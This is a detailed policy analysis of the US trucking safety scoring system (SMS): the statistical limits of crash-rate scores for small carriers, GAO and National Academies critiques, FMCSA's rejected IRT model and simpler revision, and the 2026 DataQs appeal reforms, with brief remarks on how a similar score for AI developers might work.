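If the carrier is twice as dangerous, its expected number of crashes is 0.34 and it still has a 71% chance of having none, so a clean record is the most likely outcome at either level of risk.

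Suppose one in five of these small carriers has double the average crash risk and the others have average risk. A carrier that goes 18 months without a crash has a 17% chance of being one of the dangerous ones, down from 20%. If it has at least one crash, the chance rises to 32%. A regulator who treated every five-truck carrier with a crash as dangerous would misjudge about two-thirds of them.

The same comparison works much better for a carrier with 100 trucks, which has a 13% chance of six or more crashes in 18 months at average risk and a 68% chance at double that risk. A five-truck carrier would need 30 years to build up as much evidence, and by then it would probably have different trucks, drivers and owners.

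Most carriers are in the less favorable group in this comparison. Three-quarters of those in Volpe's test had five vehicles or fewer, and 93% of all carriers in the test had no crash during the follow-up. These figures probably overstate how common crashes are among small carriers, because Volpe left out about 340,000 carriers, mostly for showing too little activity, and those carriers had only 0.89 crashes per 100 vehicles.

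Statisticians have a standard way to stop small numbers from producing extreme rates, called empirical Bayes estimation. It blends a carrier's own record with the average for all carriers. In the version that GAO set out, the estimated rate is

(α + crashes) ÷ (β + vehicles)

where α ÷ β is the average rate and β determines how much weight the average gets. For illustration, suppose β is 50 vehicles and α is 1.715, which gives Volpe's average of 3.43 per 100. A five-truck carrier with no crashes has a raw rate of 0 and an estimated rate of 3.1. With one crash, its raw rate jumps to 20, but its estimated rate is only 4.9. A carrier with 500 trucks and 34 crashes has a raw rate of 6.8 and an estimated rate of 6.5, because it has enough data to outweigh the average.

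The method removes absurd rates but cannot supply missing information, so most small carriers end up near the average, with a wide margin of error. GAO objected that FMCSA gave no margin of error with its scores.

### Groups and individual carriers

The SMS relies heavily on violations because they are more common than crashes, but they still leave much uncertainty about any one company. Volpe's strongest results come from pooling carriers. It sorted the 27,900 carriers with an Unsafe Driving percentile into 100 groups of about 279 and plotted each group's crash rate against its percentile. The points lay close to a rising line, which accounted for 78% of the variation in crash rates between groups (R² = 0.78).

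Two studies of individual carriers got much weaker results. Wells Fargo Securities studied 4,600 carriers with at least 25 vehicles and 50 inspections each. James Gimpel of the University of Maryland did a similar analysis for a trade group that was suing FMCSA for publishing scores. According to GAO, most R² values in these studies were between almost zero and 0.07.

Pooling has this effect because luck averages out. A group of 279 five-truck carriers with average risk would have about 48 crashes in 18 months on average, and a group with double the risk would have about 96. Luck would typically move these totals by only seven to ten crashes, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. But a single carrier from one group would be almost impossible to tell apart from a single carrier from the other, because the most likely number of crashes for each is zero.

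Even a perfect score can have a low R². Suppose half of a group of five-truck carriers have average risk and the other half have double that. A score that identified which were which would explain less than 3% of the variation in their crashes over 18 months, and luck would account for the rest. With 25-truck carriers, it would explain about an eighth. The Wells Fargo result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than it would be for small carriers, but no score could have come close to Volpe's 78% for the carriers in that study.

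In GAO's figures for Unsafe Driving, carriers over the threshold had twice as many crashes per vehicle as those under it, but only 38% of them crashed at all, compared with 59% of the rest. The flagged carriers averaged about 20 vehicles, against 92 for the others, so each had fewer chances to crash. Nearly all scored carriers with a single vehicle were over the threshold, because a few violations on one truck produce a very high violation rate.

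GAO also tested which violations help predict whether a carrier will crash. For 593 of the 754 regulations, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, which left about 160 with enough data to study. GAO tested violations of these regulations in 24 versions of its statistical model. Only speeding and failing to wear a seat belt were reliable predictors in every version, and only 13 violations were significant in at least half.

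Violation rates added little to simpler information in predicting which carriers would crash. GAO built one model from a carrier's size, its type of truck and whether it had crashed in the previous two years. Given one carrier that later crashed and one that did not, this model assigned the higher risk to the carrier that crashed about 75% of the time. Adding violation rates raised this to 77%. Much of the simple model's success must come from size, because a large fleet is likely to have a crash however carefully it operates. The model is therefore a poor guide to which carriers are careless.

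When Volpe's test came out, the U.S. Department of Transportation confused the two kinds of result. It announced that 79% of the carriers the SMS would have flagged had higher crash rates than those it would not have flagged. The test had found that the flagged carriers' combined crash rate was 79% higher. The announced version is impossible on Volpe's own numbers. The 24,647 flagged carriers with five vehicles or fewer had 4,336 crashes between them, so at least 20,311 of them had none. Those crash-free carriers were 47% of all 43,042 flagged carriers, so at most 53% could have had higher crash rates.

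Heavy Duty Trucking reported the same claim from FMCSA, along with a second FMCSA claim that flagged carriers had more than double the national average crash rate. The rate for all flagged carriers was actually 41% above average, and only the high-risk group had more than double the average. A shipper who read these claims could easily have concluded that a flagged company was probably dangerous.

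A score for AI developers would have to be right about individual companies, which is a harder test than being right about groups. Volpe could show that the SMS works for groups because it had hundreds of carriers at each percentile, but there are too few leading AI developers to do the same. There are more deployers, so a score for them could at least be tested the way Volpe tested the SMS.

### GAO's stricter standard and FMCSA's reply

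GAO proposed an alternative to show what FMCSA would gain by scoring only carriers with more data. The alternative required at least 20 inspections, or at least 20 vehicles for the Unsafe Driving and Crash Indicator categories. GAO dropped the peer groups and scored every carrier that met this minimum, including those with no violations.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 89,212 | 44,008 |
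| Share of all crashes involving scored carriers | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| High-risk carriers | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of high-risk carriers that crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Crashes involving high-risk carriers | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| High-risk carriers' crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

GAO's high-risk list was shorter than FMCSA's but covered nearly twice as many crashes because its carriers were larger, averaging 46 vehicles instead of 21. The crash rate per vehicle was practically the same on both lists. In 2014, FMCSA compared the two methods' crash rates and found that the carriers flagged by its own method had the higher rate in four of the seven categories and in the high-risk group.

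GAO's alternative separated good carriers from bad ones more sharply in some categories. In Unsafe Driving, carriers over the threshold had 3.5 times the crash rate of those under it, compared with 2 times under FMCSA's method. Some of that improvement may be artificial, because GAO had removed the adjustment for mileage. Without it, a fleet whose trucks drive long distances could have more violations and more crashes per vehicle even if it was no less careful. In Driver Fitness, carriers over the threshold still had a lower crash rate than those under it.

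FMCSA objected that GAO's standard would leave about 90% of carriers outside its priorities. That figure is plausible, since GAO could score only 44,008 carriers, about 8% of the 525,000 that FMCSA counted as active. But FMCSA's existing method gave a percentile to only 92,000 carriers, so it already left out more than 80%. GAO pointed out that FMCSA could still investigate unscored carriers after a complaint or target them in special inspection campaigns.

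FMCSA's better argument is that the SMS works for small carriers as a group. In Volpe's test, flagged carriers with five vehicles or fewer had a crash rate 137% above that of unflagged carriers of the same size, compared with a 60% difference for carriers with more than 500 vehicles. FMCSA also wants to reach small companies before they develop bad habits and grow. A minimum of 20 vehicles or 20 inspections would exclude most small companies.

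The dispute is partly about whether flagging a carrier that never crashes is a mistake. GAO treated visits to the 4,393 high-risk carriers that never crashed as resources that FMCSA could have used better elsewhere. That is too harsh, because a small carrier with double the normal risk will usually have no crash in 18 months, and finding bad brakes there is still useful. But GAO was right that investigators' time is limited. On average, a flagged carrier with five vehicles or fewer had 0.18 crashes during Volpe's follow-up, while one with more than 500 vehicles had 65. If an investigation cut each carrier's crashes by 10%, it would prevent several hundred times as many at the large carrier, although investigating the large carrier would also take much longer.

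Both sides can therefore be right, because the SMS is good enough for deciding which small carriers should get a warning letter but too imprecise to show that a particular one is dangerous. FMCSA later came close to agreeing in its slides for a research meeting, *Safety Measurement System Effectiveness* (FMCSA, 2015), which state that the SMS is not meant to forecast a single company's crashes. In 2014, GAO had understood such forecasting to be one of the score's purposes.

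### The evidence FMCSA cites in 2026

In its June 2026 methodology document, FMCSA still cites the Michigan, American Transportation Research Institute and Volpe studies as evidence that the SMS is effective, but does not list GAO's test with them. The most recent crashes in Volpe's test happened in June 2012, and FMCSA has changed the SMS many times since, for example by leaving out some unpreventable crashes. The 79% figure therefore describes an earlier version of the score, applied to the industry as it was more than a decade ago.

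Anyone designing a new test would also have to decide whether the score is meant to predict crashes or prevent them. The National Academies panel noted in 2017 that a system built purely for prediction would give more weight to past crashes and use only the violations that strongly predict crashes. A system built for prevention could use a wider range of violations. FMCSA has mostly defended the SMS as a tool for prevention, while citing crash prediction as proof that it works. To show that the SMS prevents crashes, the agency would need evidence that carriers have fewer crashes because it contacted them. None of these four comparisons of crash rates can provide that evidence.

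## Two attempts to repair the trucking score

Congress ordered an outside review of the SMS in 2015, in the same law that took freight carriers' results out of public view. The National Academies panel published its review in June 2017. It found the SMS's design reasonable but thought the severity weights relied too much on expert opinion. Like GAO, it also objected that the scores had no margin of error. The panel recommended a statistical model to fix both problems. FMCSA built the model, but rejected it in 2023 and proposed a simpler revision. The agency approved that revision in November 2024 but had not put it into use by June 2026.

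### Inferring a safety culture from violations

The panel's model uses item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. An examiner can see which questions a pupil gets right but cannot observe the pupil's ability directly. Questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong pupils from weak ones. IRT estimates both these properties and each pupil's ability from the same set of answers.

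For trucking, the hidden quantity is a carrier's safety culture, and each type of violation works like an exam question. Careless carriers are more likely to commit most types of violation, but some types are stronger evidence of safety culture than others. *About item response theory models and how they work* (Sedransk, 2018) gives the deliberately silly example of recording whether an operator's birthday has a 5 in it. About one operator in ten would have such a birthday, so it would look like a fairly rare violation, but the model would give it no weight because it has nothing to do with safety.

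The central equation is

logit(p_ik) = β_k + α_k θ_i

p_ik is the probability that an inspector who checks carrier i for violation k will find it. The logit of p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which converts a probability into a number that can take any value. θ_i is the carrier's safety culture. Its values across carriers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an average carrier has a value of 0. β_k reflects how common the violation is at an average carrier. α_k is how strongly the violation is related to safety culture, and it replaces the severity weight. A higher θ means a less safe carrier in the panel's ranking examples, but a safer one in the chapter that introduces the model.

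*Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus 2017), an appendix to the panel's report, fitted a small version of the model to 865 large carriers and 35 types of Unsafe Driving violation. For speeding by 6 to 10 miles per hour, β was −3.6 and α was 0.760, so an average carrier has a 2.7% chance of this violation at each inspection. A carrier with a θ of 2, which is worse than about 98% of carriers, has a logit of −3.6 + 0.760 × 2 = −2.08, or an 11.1% chance. For speeding by 15 miles per hour or more, β was −5.3 and α was 0.459, so the chance rises only from 0.5% for an average carrier to 1.2% for one with a θ of 2. Mild speeding was the better sign of a poor safety culture, even though fast speeding is more dangerous.

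Nobody knows any carrier's θ in advance, so the model has to estimate it together with the violation rates. Sedransk describes a slow but simple method. It starts with a rough ranking of the carriers and works out how often carriers at each level have each violation. It then uses those rates to score the carriers again, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The panel preferred a Bayesian method, which starts from expert opinion about each violation and gradually overrides it with data. A separate part of the model estimates how often inspectors stop different kinds of carrier, so that a carrier does not look worse just because it uses heavily policed roads.

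All of this assumes that a violation means about the same thing at every carrier. Sedransk doubted this, because the industry includes both long-distance chemical haulage and short trips from farm to market. Sedransk thought the model's success would depend on how well FMCSA dealt with such differences.

### Ranking carriers with their uncertainty

The SMS gives a carrier with five inspections a percentile that looks as exact as that of a carrier with five thousand. The National Academies panel wanted FMCSA to rank carriers by the probability that they really are among the worst:

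S_i = Prob(θ_i is in the worst q% of scores, given the data)

In the panel's example, FMCSA acts on the worst 20% of ten carriers, which is two carriers. If it went by estimated scores, it would choose the first and second. The chance that the first carrier's true score is beyond the cut-off is almost 100%, but the second carrier's estimated score is very imprecise, and its chance is only 60%. The third carrier's estimated score is slightly better but much more precise, and its chance is 96%. FMCSA should therefore act on the first and third carriers.

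This ranking would favour small carriers. A carrier that FMCSA knows almost nothing about has about a 20% chance of being in the worst 20%, so it ranks far below a large carrier with a long bad record. The panel warned that it would be very difficult for the model to classify small carriers as unsafe unless FMCSA ranked them separately.

The panel also suggested a way to replace the percentile with a fixed standard. FMCSA would use past data to estimate the crash rate for each value of θ. It would then flag a carrier only if it was, say, 80% sure that the carrier's crash rate exceeded a chosen limit. If the whole industry became safer, FMCSA would flag fewer carriers.

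The panel gave FMCSA two years to develop the model and recommended adopting it only if it proved good at identifying carriers for intervention. Because the model would involve 20 to 30 million observations and hundreds of variables, outside specialists would have to build it, but the panel thought FMCSA's own staff could maintain it.

### Why FMCSA rejected the model

FMCSA finished its study of the model in 2019 and announced its decision four years later, in FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023). It gave five reasons:

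- The model was heavily biased towards flagging small carriers with few inspections and little time on the road.
- It did not adjust for mileage or fleet size in Unsafe Driving, so the carriers it flagged there had much lower crash rates than those the SMS flagged.
- Most carriers and members of the public could not readily understand it.
- A carrier could not compute its own result or see how a particular violation had affected it.
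- It took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the SMS.

The bias towards small carriers is surprising because the panel had expected the opposite. FMCSA did not say whether it had ranked carriers by probability, as the panel proposed, or by estimated score. It also gave no crash rates for the carriers that the model flagged.

FMCSA added that the model's results were similar to those of the SMS once it applied the same peer groups and minimum records. This argument is stronger because it suggests that the extra statistics made little difference. Spertus had similarly found that a large carrier's θ was almost interchangeable with its number of violations per inspection. The rank correlation between θ and crashes per mile was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Spertus called this a toy model and warned against using it to judge the full one.

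The version FMCSA tested did not adjust for mileage, a fault FMCSA could have corrected. Spertus had already suggested that miles might be a better denominator than inspections for Unsafe Driving. FMCSA reported no test of a model built that way.

Some evidence suggests that people found IRT hard to understand. Transport Topics' *Some Carriers Worry How Proposed Safety Scoring Could Affect Them* reports that regulators struggled to define it in plain language after a public meeting. Even OOIDA's *What is IRT* (2021), a one-page guide for owner-drivers, describes the model as a "mathematized hypothesis". The basic idea is fairly simple, but the weights could be hard to defend. A safety manager might have to explain to a driver why going 8 miles per hour over the limit counts for more than going 20 over.

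The panel had listed better transparency as one of the model's advantages, meaning that analysts could use data to check how informative each violation was. FMCSA used "transparency" to mean that a carrier could check its own result.

FMCSA was partly right that carriers could not do this with IRT, because estimating α and β requires every carrier's data. But if FMCSA published those values, anyone could estimate a carrier's θ from that carrier's inspections alone, by finding the θ that makes its record most likely. A website could do the calculation and show how the result would change if one violation were absent. Carriers cannot work out their whole result under the SMS either. Tarn Freight could check its measure with a calculator, but its percentile depended on the records of 999 other carriers.

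Keeping α and β fixed would also have made the long running time less of a problem. The panel wanted the values re-estimated every month, but FMCSA could have re-estimated them once a year and used them to score carriers each month. A four-week run would still have made changes to the model slow to test.

None of the five reasons concerns the margin of error, although it was one of the panel's main arguments for IRT. FMCSA could have added a margin of error to the SMS without adopting IRT.

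Five of the seven commenters who addressed the decision supported FMCSA, according to its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). They included the American Trucking Associations, a large trade body, which wanted a method that was easy to explain to drivers. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running IRT alongside the SMS, which could have produced the crash figures missing from FMCSA's announcement. SambaSafety, a software company, said its own IRT models were better than the existing scores (Transport Topics' *Delays Continue for Potential New FMCSA System to Score Carrier Safety*), but this is weak evidence because it comes from the models' vendor.

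### The simpler revision

FMCSA based its alternative partly on what it learned while testing IRT. The revision replaces the 1-to-10 severity scale with weights of 1 and 2. A violation gets a 2 if it led the inspector to take the truck or driver off the road. In Unsafe Driving, a violation gets a 2 if it can disqualify a driver. All other violations get a 1.

FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) reports a test of this scale using records from September 2016 to September 2018 and crashes over the following two years. Carriers flagged when every violation had a weight of 1 had 6.71 crashes per 100 vehicles. Those flagged when similar violations were grouped together and given weights of 1 or 2 had 6.95. The national average was 5.00. FMCSA concluded that recording a violation matters more than weighting it precisely. Several trade bodies agreed that the old scale was too complicated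 but doubted that two levels could separate serious violations from minor ones.

The grouping deals with inspectors who record the same fault differently, for example by reporting defective brakes under one general code or several specific ones. The revision put 973 codes into 116 groups and counts each group only once per inspection. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to the SMS Methodology* gives later figures of more than 2,000 codes and about 100 groups. Grouping has little effect on which carriers are flagged, since 97% were the same with and without it.

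The revision also changes the categories. Drug and alcohol violations, which turn up in only 0.1% of driver inspections, move into Unsafe Driving, along with violations for driving after an order to stop. Vehicle Maintenance splits into faults a driver could notice by walking around the truck and faults a mechanic would be more likely to find. FMCSA first called the new divisions "safety categories", but changed the name to "compliance categories" at the suggestion of the American Trucking Associations. Another commenter had worried that lawyers would use the word "safety" against carriers.

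The new percentiles are meant to stop a carrier's score from jumping when it moves into a different peer group. In FMCSA's illustration, a carrier has 9 inspections and an Hours-of-Service measure of 1.41. That measure would put it at the 51st percentile among carriers with 5 inspections and at the 73rd among carriers with 13. Since 9 is halfway between 5 and 13, the carrier's "proportionate percentile" is 62. With 10 inspections and the same measure, it would be 65.

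FMCSA would normally update these reference points once a year. Between updates, a carrier's percentile would depend only on its own record, so it would no longer worsen just because competitors had improved. When FMCSA compared two consecutive months, it found 261 cases under the existing method in which a carrier's measure improved but its percentile worsened by more than 10 points, and none under the new method.

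In the inspection-based categories, a carrier would get a percentile only if it had a violation in that category within the past 12 months. This would remove 1,081 carriers from the flagged list. These carriers had 4.36 crashes per 100 vehicles, slightly below average, and 60% were no longer active in interstate trucking two years later.

Since February 2023, carriers have been able to log in to a preview website and see their own results under the revision. The public can see only an example carrier. FMCSA's test gives the following results for the whole package:

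| Category | Crashes per 100 vehicles: current | Crashes per 100 vehicles: revised | Flagged carriers: current | Flagged carriers: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | 10.32 | 10.63 | 12,786 | 13,353 |
| Crash Indicator | 9.77 | 9.83 | 8,822 | 8,926 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | 8.54 | 8.81 | 23,493 | 24,207 |
| Vehicle Maintenance (either part) | 8.06 | 7.47 | 18,764 | 22,092 |
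| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | 5.51 | Merged | 805 | Merged |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | 6.55 | 4.91 | 490 | 253 |
| Driver Fitness | 3.75 | 3.56 | 2,313 | 1,747 |
| Any category | 7.08 | 7.77 | 50,002 | 51,311 |

The revision would flag 3% more carriers, and their combined crash rate would be 10% higher. Most of that improvement comes from raising the intervention thresholds in Driver Fitness and Hazardous Materials Compliance by 10 points. The higher thresholds removed 463 carriers with a crash rate of 4.15, which raised the rate among flagged carriers from 7.19 to 7.77. For so few carriers to change the average that much, they must have owned about 16% of all the flagged vehicles, or roughly 400 each. FMCSA could presumably have achieved most of the gain by raising the same thresholds in the existing SMS.

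Carriers flagged in those two categories would still have crash rates below the national average. OOIDA, the owner-drivers' association, asked whether FMCSA should use the categories at all if a carrier has to be worse than 90% of its peers before the agency acts. FMCSA replied that the categories can still help carriers find patterns of non-compliance.

FMCSA approved the revision in November 2024 but left the launch date to a later notice. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* describes the overhaul as "still in the pipeline" and quotes a former FMCSA chief safety officer who wanted the agency to launch it that year. In June 2026, nine years after the panel's review, FMCSA was still using essentially the same system. Its methodology document still had the old categories, the fixed peer groups and severity weights of 1 to 10.

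### Accuracy and a score that people can check

FMCSA presented its decision as a choice between a complicated model and a score that carriers can understand. Using simple severity weights probably reduces accuracy only a little, but FMCSA published crash rates only for the simplest schemes it tested, not for the weights it had derived from IRT.

Simplicity may be a bigger drawback where inspectors in some states are stricter than in others. FMCSA tried a correction for this during its IRT work but decided not to adopt it. It found that the correction did not help identify high-risk carriers, and it worried that discounting violations from strict states would discourage those states from enforcing the rules. But a correction can make the scores fairer to individual carriers even if it leaves the flagged group's crash rate unchanged.

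FMCSA could use a complicated model and still produce a score that carriers can check. It could use the model once a year to choose the weights, then publish them in a short table that carriers can apply to their own records. The new percentiles already work similarly, since FMCSA needs every carrier's data to set the yearly reference points but only one carrier's data to update its score. The agency could also publish a range next to each percentile, so that a score based on five inspections would not look precise.

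There are too few leading AI developers to estimate weights this way, since even Spertus's toy model used 865 carriers. The designers of a score would have to judge how informative each type of incident is. If they published a short scale, anyone, including the developers, could see and dispute those choices.

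## How carriers contest their records

FMCSA kept the SMS simple partly so that carriers could check their own results. A carrier that finds an error still has to persuade someone to correct it, usually the state agency that made the record. Carriers request corrections through DataQs, which FMCSA set up after Congress required federal agencies to let people correct the data they publish. Drivers use DataQs too, because trucking companies can look up an applicant's inspection history before hiring.

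In 2024, DataQs received 63,548 requests about inspections and violations and 8,314 about crashes, according to FMCSA's *Revisions to DataQs Requirements for MCSAP Grant Funding* (2026), the notice that reformed the system. FMCSA publishes information on about 3 million inspections and more than 180,000 vehicles involved in crashes each year, so there were about 2 requests per 100 inspections and 5 per 100 vehicles in crashes. The actual error rates could be higher or lower, because some requests are unfounded and some carriers never contest real errors.

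### A phone violation in Michigan

*Red tape, deaf ears*, an article in the owner-driver magazine Overdrive, gives an account from Leander Richmond, who owns a small Michigan fleet called Eagle Express. An officer in the state stopped one of his drivers and recorded a violation of the federal ban on using a hand-held phone while driving, but did not write a ticket. Richmond maintained that the driver was using the phone only for navigation, which the ban does not cover, and that the officer had looked at the phone and seen this.

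Richmond asked the state to remove the violation. The officer stood by it, a state police sergeant agreed, and the state refused. The first attempt took more than eight months. Months into the dispute, Richmond wrote to the state's attorney general and copied the police. He quoted the federal rule and complained that, without a ticket, he had no court where he could contest the charge. A police lieutenant eventually agreed with him.

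The delay hurt carriers because FMCSA gives recent violations the most weight. A violation stays in the score for two years, and its monthly time weights add up to 42, with 22 of that falling in the first eight months. If a state takes eight months to remove a false violation, the violation has already done more than half of the harm it could do to the carrier's score.

Richmond's case also illustrates an old complaint about DataQs, that the officer who wrote a violation could decide the challenge to it. According to a 2023 FMCSA notice in the Federal Register, most requests went to the state agency that had supplied the record. A carrier that lost could ask for reconsideration, but in many cases the same reviewer decided again, and that decision was final. An OOIDA compliance specialist told Overdrive that this was little better than arguing with the officer at the roadside. When OOIDA challenged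 incorrect information about a carrier in Georgia, the state replied that the inspecting officer had verified it at the time. OOIDA appealed with an accident report showing that the equipment did not match, and the state quickly corrected the record.

Some states had already separated the two roles. In Minnesota, an administrator collected evidence from both sides and made the first decision. If the carrier appealed, a panel of three heard from the carrier and the inspector. One panelist came from the trucking industry, usually a fleet's safety director. Overdrive's *Two states, CVSA lead way in countering DataQs appeals bias* reports that Minnesota had more than 350 requests of the most contentious types in 2019 but needed only four or five panels. Arizona's similar system typically handled one to three appeals a quarter.

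### How often challenges succeed

The most detailed success rates are from 2019. They come from FMCSA data in the first of those articles and in Overdrive's *Correcting errors with DataQs*.

| Type of request | Share that led to a change |
|---|---|
| Wrong carrier on a crash record | 89% |
| Wrong carrier on an inspection record | 82% |
| All informational errors, including wrong carriers and duplicates | 78% |
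| Violation without a ticket | 39% |
| All requests | About 65% |

Carriers can often prove informational errors with documents. Payne Trucking, a Virginia fleet with 130 trucks, once had a crash on its record involving an owner-driver who no longer worked for it. It won its challenge with a large amount of paperwork showing that the driver had left. But a dispute over a violation may come down to the driver's word against the officer's.

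*FMCSA Revamps DataQs to Improve Fairness, Speed of Reviews* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes a consultant who uses the 39% figure as evidence of how hard it is to challenge a violation. But the figure could mean either that reviewers favour officers or that officers are usually right. To find out which, FMCSA could ask outside experts to reconsider a random sample of the refused requests.

Differences between states are just as hard to interpret. The Kansas Highway Patrol said it made changes in 40% to 45% of cases, well below the national average. OOIDA's specialist thought Kansas almost never changed anything. An undated Heavy Duty Trucking article names Kansas, California and Florida as states that often respond well, and New Mexico, Missouri and Michigan as less responsive. Missouri's explanation is that most of the requests it receives have no merit. Requests should succeed less often in a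 state with careful inspectors, because its records contain fewer errors.

Large fleets do somewhat better than small ones. In 2019, carriers with more than 500 trucks succeeded in 69% of their inspection requests, compared with 51% for carriers with two to five trucks. Large fleets can pay someone to collect registration, insurance and driving-time records. Carriers with a single truck still succeeded 62% of the time, perhaps because the owner was usually also the driver and knew what had happened. Success rates leave out carriers that have stopped filing requests. Clark Freight Lines, which has 180 trucks, told Overdrive that it had largely given up challenging violations.

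### What changed in 2026

FMCSA's first proposal, in 2023, was to hear final appeals itself, but only if they raised a significant question about what a rule or policy meant. In one of its examples, a driver had mounted his electronic logging device on the centre console. The inspector said the device was out of the driver's view, while the driver argued that "visible" only meant not hidden. Richmond's argument about navigation was similar and might have qualified. A driver who claimed that the device had malfunctioned would normally have had no appeal, because that is a dispute about facts.

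The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement agencies and industry members, objected that a federal appeal was not worth the effort if it excluded most requests. FMCSA came to a similar conclusion and dropped the plan in July 2025, as Overdrive's *DataQs reform* (2025) reports. Instead, it decided to set rules for the states' own reviews, which it published in April 2026:

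| Stage | Who may decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | The state agency. The officer who wrote the violation cannot be the only person who decides to refuse a change. | 21 days |
| Reconsideration | An expert or panel in the same agency. The officer, the officer's immediate supervisor and anyone who made the first decision cannot take part. | 21 days |
| Final review | A senior official, or another process that the state can show is independent. Nobody involved in the earlier decisions can take part. | 45 days |

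At the first stage, the issuing officer can still grant a request alone, or refuse it together with a colleague. The rule at this stage is therefore narrower than the headline of Overdrive's *DataQs reform* (2026), which described a ban on decisions by the issuing officer.

Carriers have three years from an inspection, or five from a crash, to contest the record. They have 30 days to appeal each refusal. If the state asks for more information, the carrier has 14 days to send it, and the state's time limit pauses until the carrier responds.

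Under these rules, Richmond would have received a first answer within three weeks. If the state had refused, it would have had to name the person who decided, list the evidence and give specific reasons. Richmond would then have known whether the state doubted his account of the phone or interpreted the ban differently. To appeal, he would have had to explain what the state got wrong, since a state can reject an appeal that only expresses disagreement. If the sergeant was the officer's immediate supervisor, someone else would have had to decide the reconsideration. The final review would have gone to a senior official, perhaps the lieutenant who eventually agreed with Richmond, with no need for a letter to the attorney general.

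All three stages would have taken at most 87 days if Richmond had appealed immediately each time, or 147 days if he had waited the full 30 days before each appeal. If he had made his first request right after the inspection, the violation would have done between a fifth and a third of its possible harm by the end of the third stage, instead of more than half. But new evidence could have prolonged the case. If, during an appeal, a carrier introduces relevant evidence that the reviewer did not ask for, the request goes back to the initial review and the time limits start again.

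Several states were already faster than the rules require. Overdrive's *FMCSA's state DataQs reform sparks call for 'frivolous'-challenge penalties* (2026) gives average times of 4.6 days in Kansas and 13.3 in Texas for 2025, and 15.1 in South Carolina over three years. South Carolina put the national average at 26.1 days. Tennessee already aimed to resolve every request within 16 days, and a police lieutenant there worried that the new procedure might slow the state down. The magazine contacted 49 states, and none of the first six to reply expected to change how they handled requests. States with slow or unfair procedures may have been less willing to answer.

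FMCSA can enforce the rules through funding because it made them a condition of the Motor Carrier Safety Assistance Program, its largest grant program, which supports more than 12,000 state and local enforcement officers. Each state had to submit a plan for FMCSA's approval, and FMCSA will check every year what percentage of requests the state decides on time. OOIDA and the bus company Greyhound wanted FMCSA to withhold funds from states that did not comply. The Truckload Carriers Association feared that losing funds would make slow states even slower. FMCSA said it would address unjustified delays when it evaluated each state's grant, but did not set a specific penalty.

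On 16 October 2026, FMCSA announced that all 50 states had put the new procedures in place. FleetOwner reports that Washington, D.C., and the US territories also comply. The announcement is evidence that the procedures exist, but not that states meet the deadlines or make better decisions. FMCSA plans to publish figures on timeliness once it has enough data, but those figures will not show how many refusals were correct.

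### The choices that remain in dispute

The carrier has the burden of proof at every stage. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the violation stays on the record. A driver who receives a ticket is better off, because a court has to find that the driver broke the law.

Police agencies in California and Kansas supported putting the burden of proof on the carrier. One practical reason to do so is that states could not defend 3 million inspections a year if carriers only had to express doubt. But the state often has the best evidence. Missouri takes photos and video of almost every stop, and Texas uses recordings from officers' body cameras to answer challenges. When states refuse a request, FMCSA requires them to list the evidence they reviewed, but not to give the carrier a copy. Leaving the burden on carriers would be fairer if states shared their recordings.

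Even good evidence may not be enough to overturn a violation. Triple R Logistics, a carrier, told FMCSA about a driver cited for a broken warning lamp on the anti-lock brakes. The driver filmed the lamp working right after the inspection, and a mechanic confirmed that it worked. According to the company, the state rejected its challenge and warned it about a $10,000 fine for false documents. A loose connection could have made the lamp fail a few minutes before the filming, but that would not make the film a false document.

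The Truckload Carriers Association warned that reviewers could still be biased if they all worked for the same agency. Brown (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Need for an Independent Final Appeal in DataQs Reform*, drawing on experience as a driver, fleet owner and safety manager. Brown supports roadside enforcement but thinks carriers should be able to take an unresolved dispute outside the state system that produced the record. FMCSA lets a state ask an outside panel for a recommendation, but a state official can still make the decision.

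Independent panels also have drawbacks. Tennessee tried one and gave it up because some members lacked expertise and slowed the process. The California Highway Patrol thought it would be difficult to assemble a panel almost every day. That is probably less of a problem in smaller states, since Minnesota holds only a handful of panels a year. Nebraska has had a panel for more than a decade, and a lieutenant there could remember it meeting only twice. Appeals may become more common now that every state has to explain how to make one, but most states could probably still manage an outside panel for final reviews.

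CVSA proposed testing a national appeals process with members from enforcement and industry. Overdrive's *DataQs reform trial nears but lingering problems bother industry* reports that FMCSA turned down the first version but asked CVSA to keep looking for improvements. CVSA argued that it should run the panels itself, partly because a panel convened by a state may fall under that state's administrative procedure laws, which would bring in rules of evidence, filing fees and court appeals.

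Unlike most states, Missouri has FMCSA's local office make the final decision on disputes, and the state said in spring 2026 that it would continue this practice. The practice seems to conflict with the new rules, under which FMCSA may help a state interpret regulations but will not resolve disputes.

**What happens when a state is late.** Greyhound suggested that a carrier should automatically win a challenge if the state causes a long delay and lose if the carrier does. FMCSA refused because it wants every decision to depend on whether the record is correct. Automatic wins would delete some accurate violations, and carriers could make a state miss its deadlines by flooding it with requests. Under the current rule, though, delays by either side can hurt the carrier. The state will usually close a request if the carrier misses its 14-day deadline, although the carrier can reopen it by sending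 the information. When the state misses its 21-day deadline, the violation stays in the carrier's score for longer.

Some commenters asked FMCSA to hide disputed records from its public websites until the state decided. FMCSA replied that carriers would then file baseless requests to make their records look better for a while. FMCSA could avoid most of that problem by leaving a violation out of the score only after the state missed its deadline, and restoring the violation if the state later upheld it.

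**False and baseless requests.** The Kansas Highway Patrol feared that more stages would give dishonest carriers more chances to submit forged documents. *Resolving a Request for Data Review*, FMCSA's guidance for state analysts, tells them to look out for falsified papers. Missouri received about 2,800 requests in the year before the reform and described a large majority as false. A Texas police major said many officers wanted FMCSA to impose some consequence for frivolous requests.

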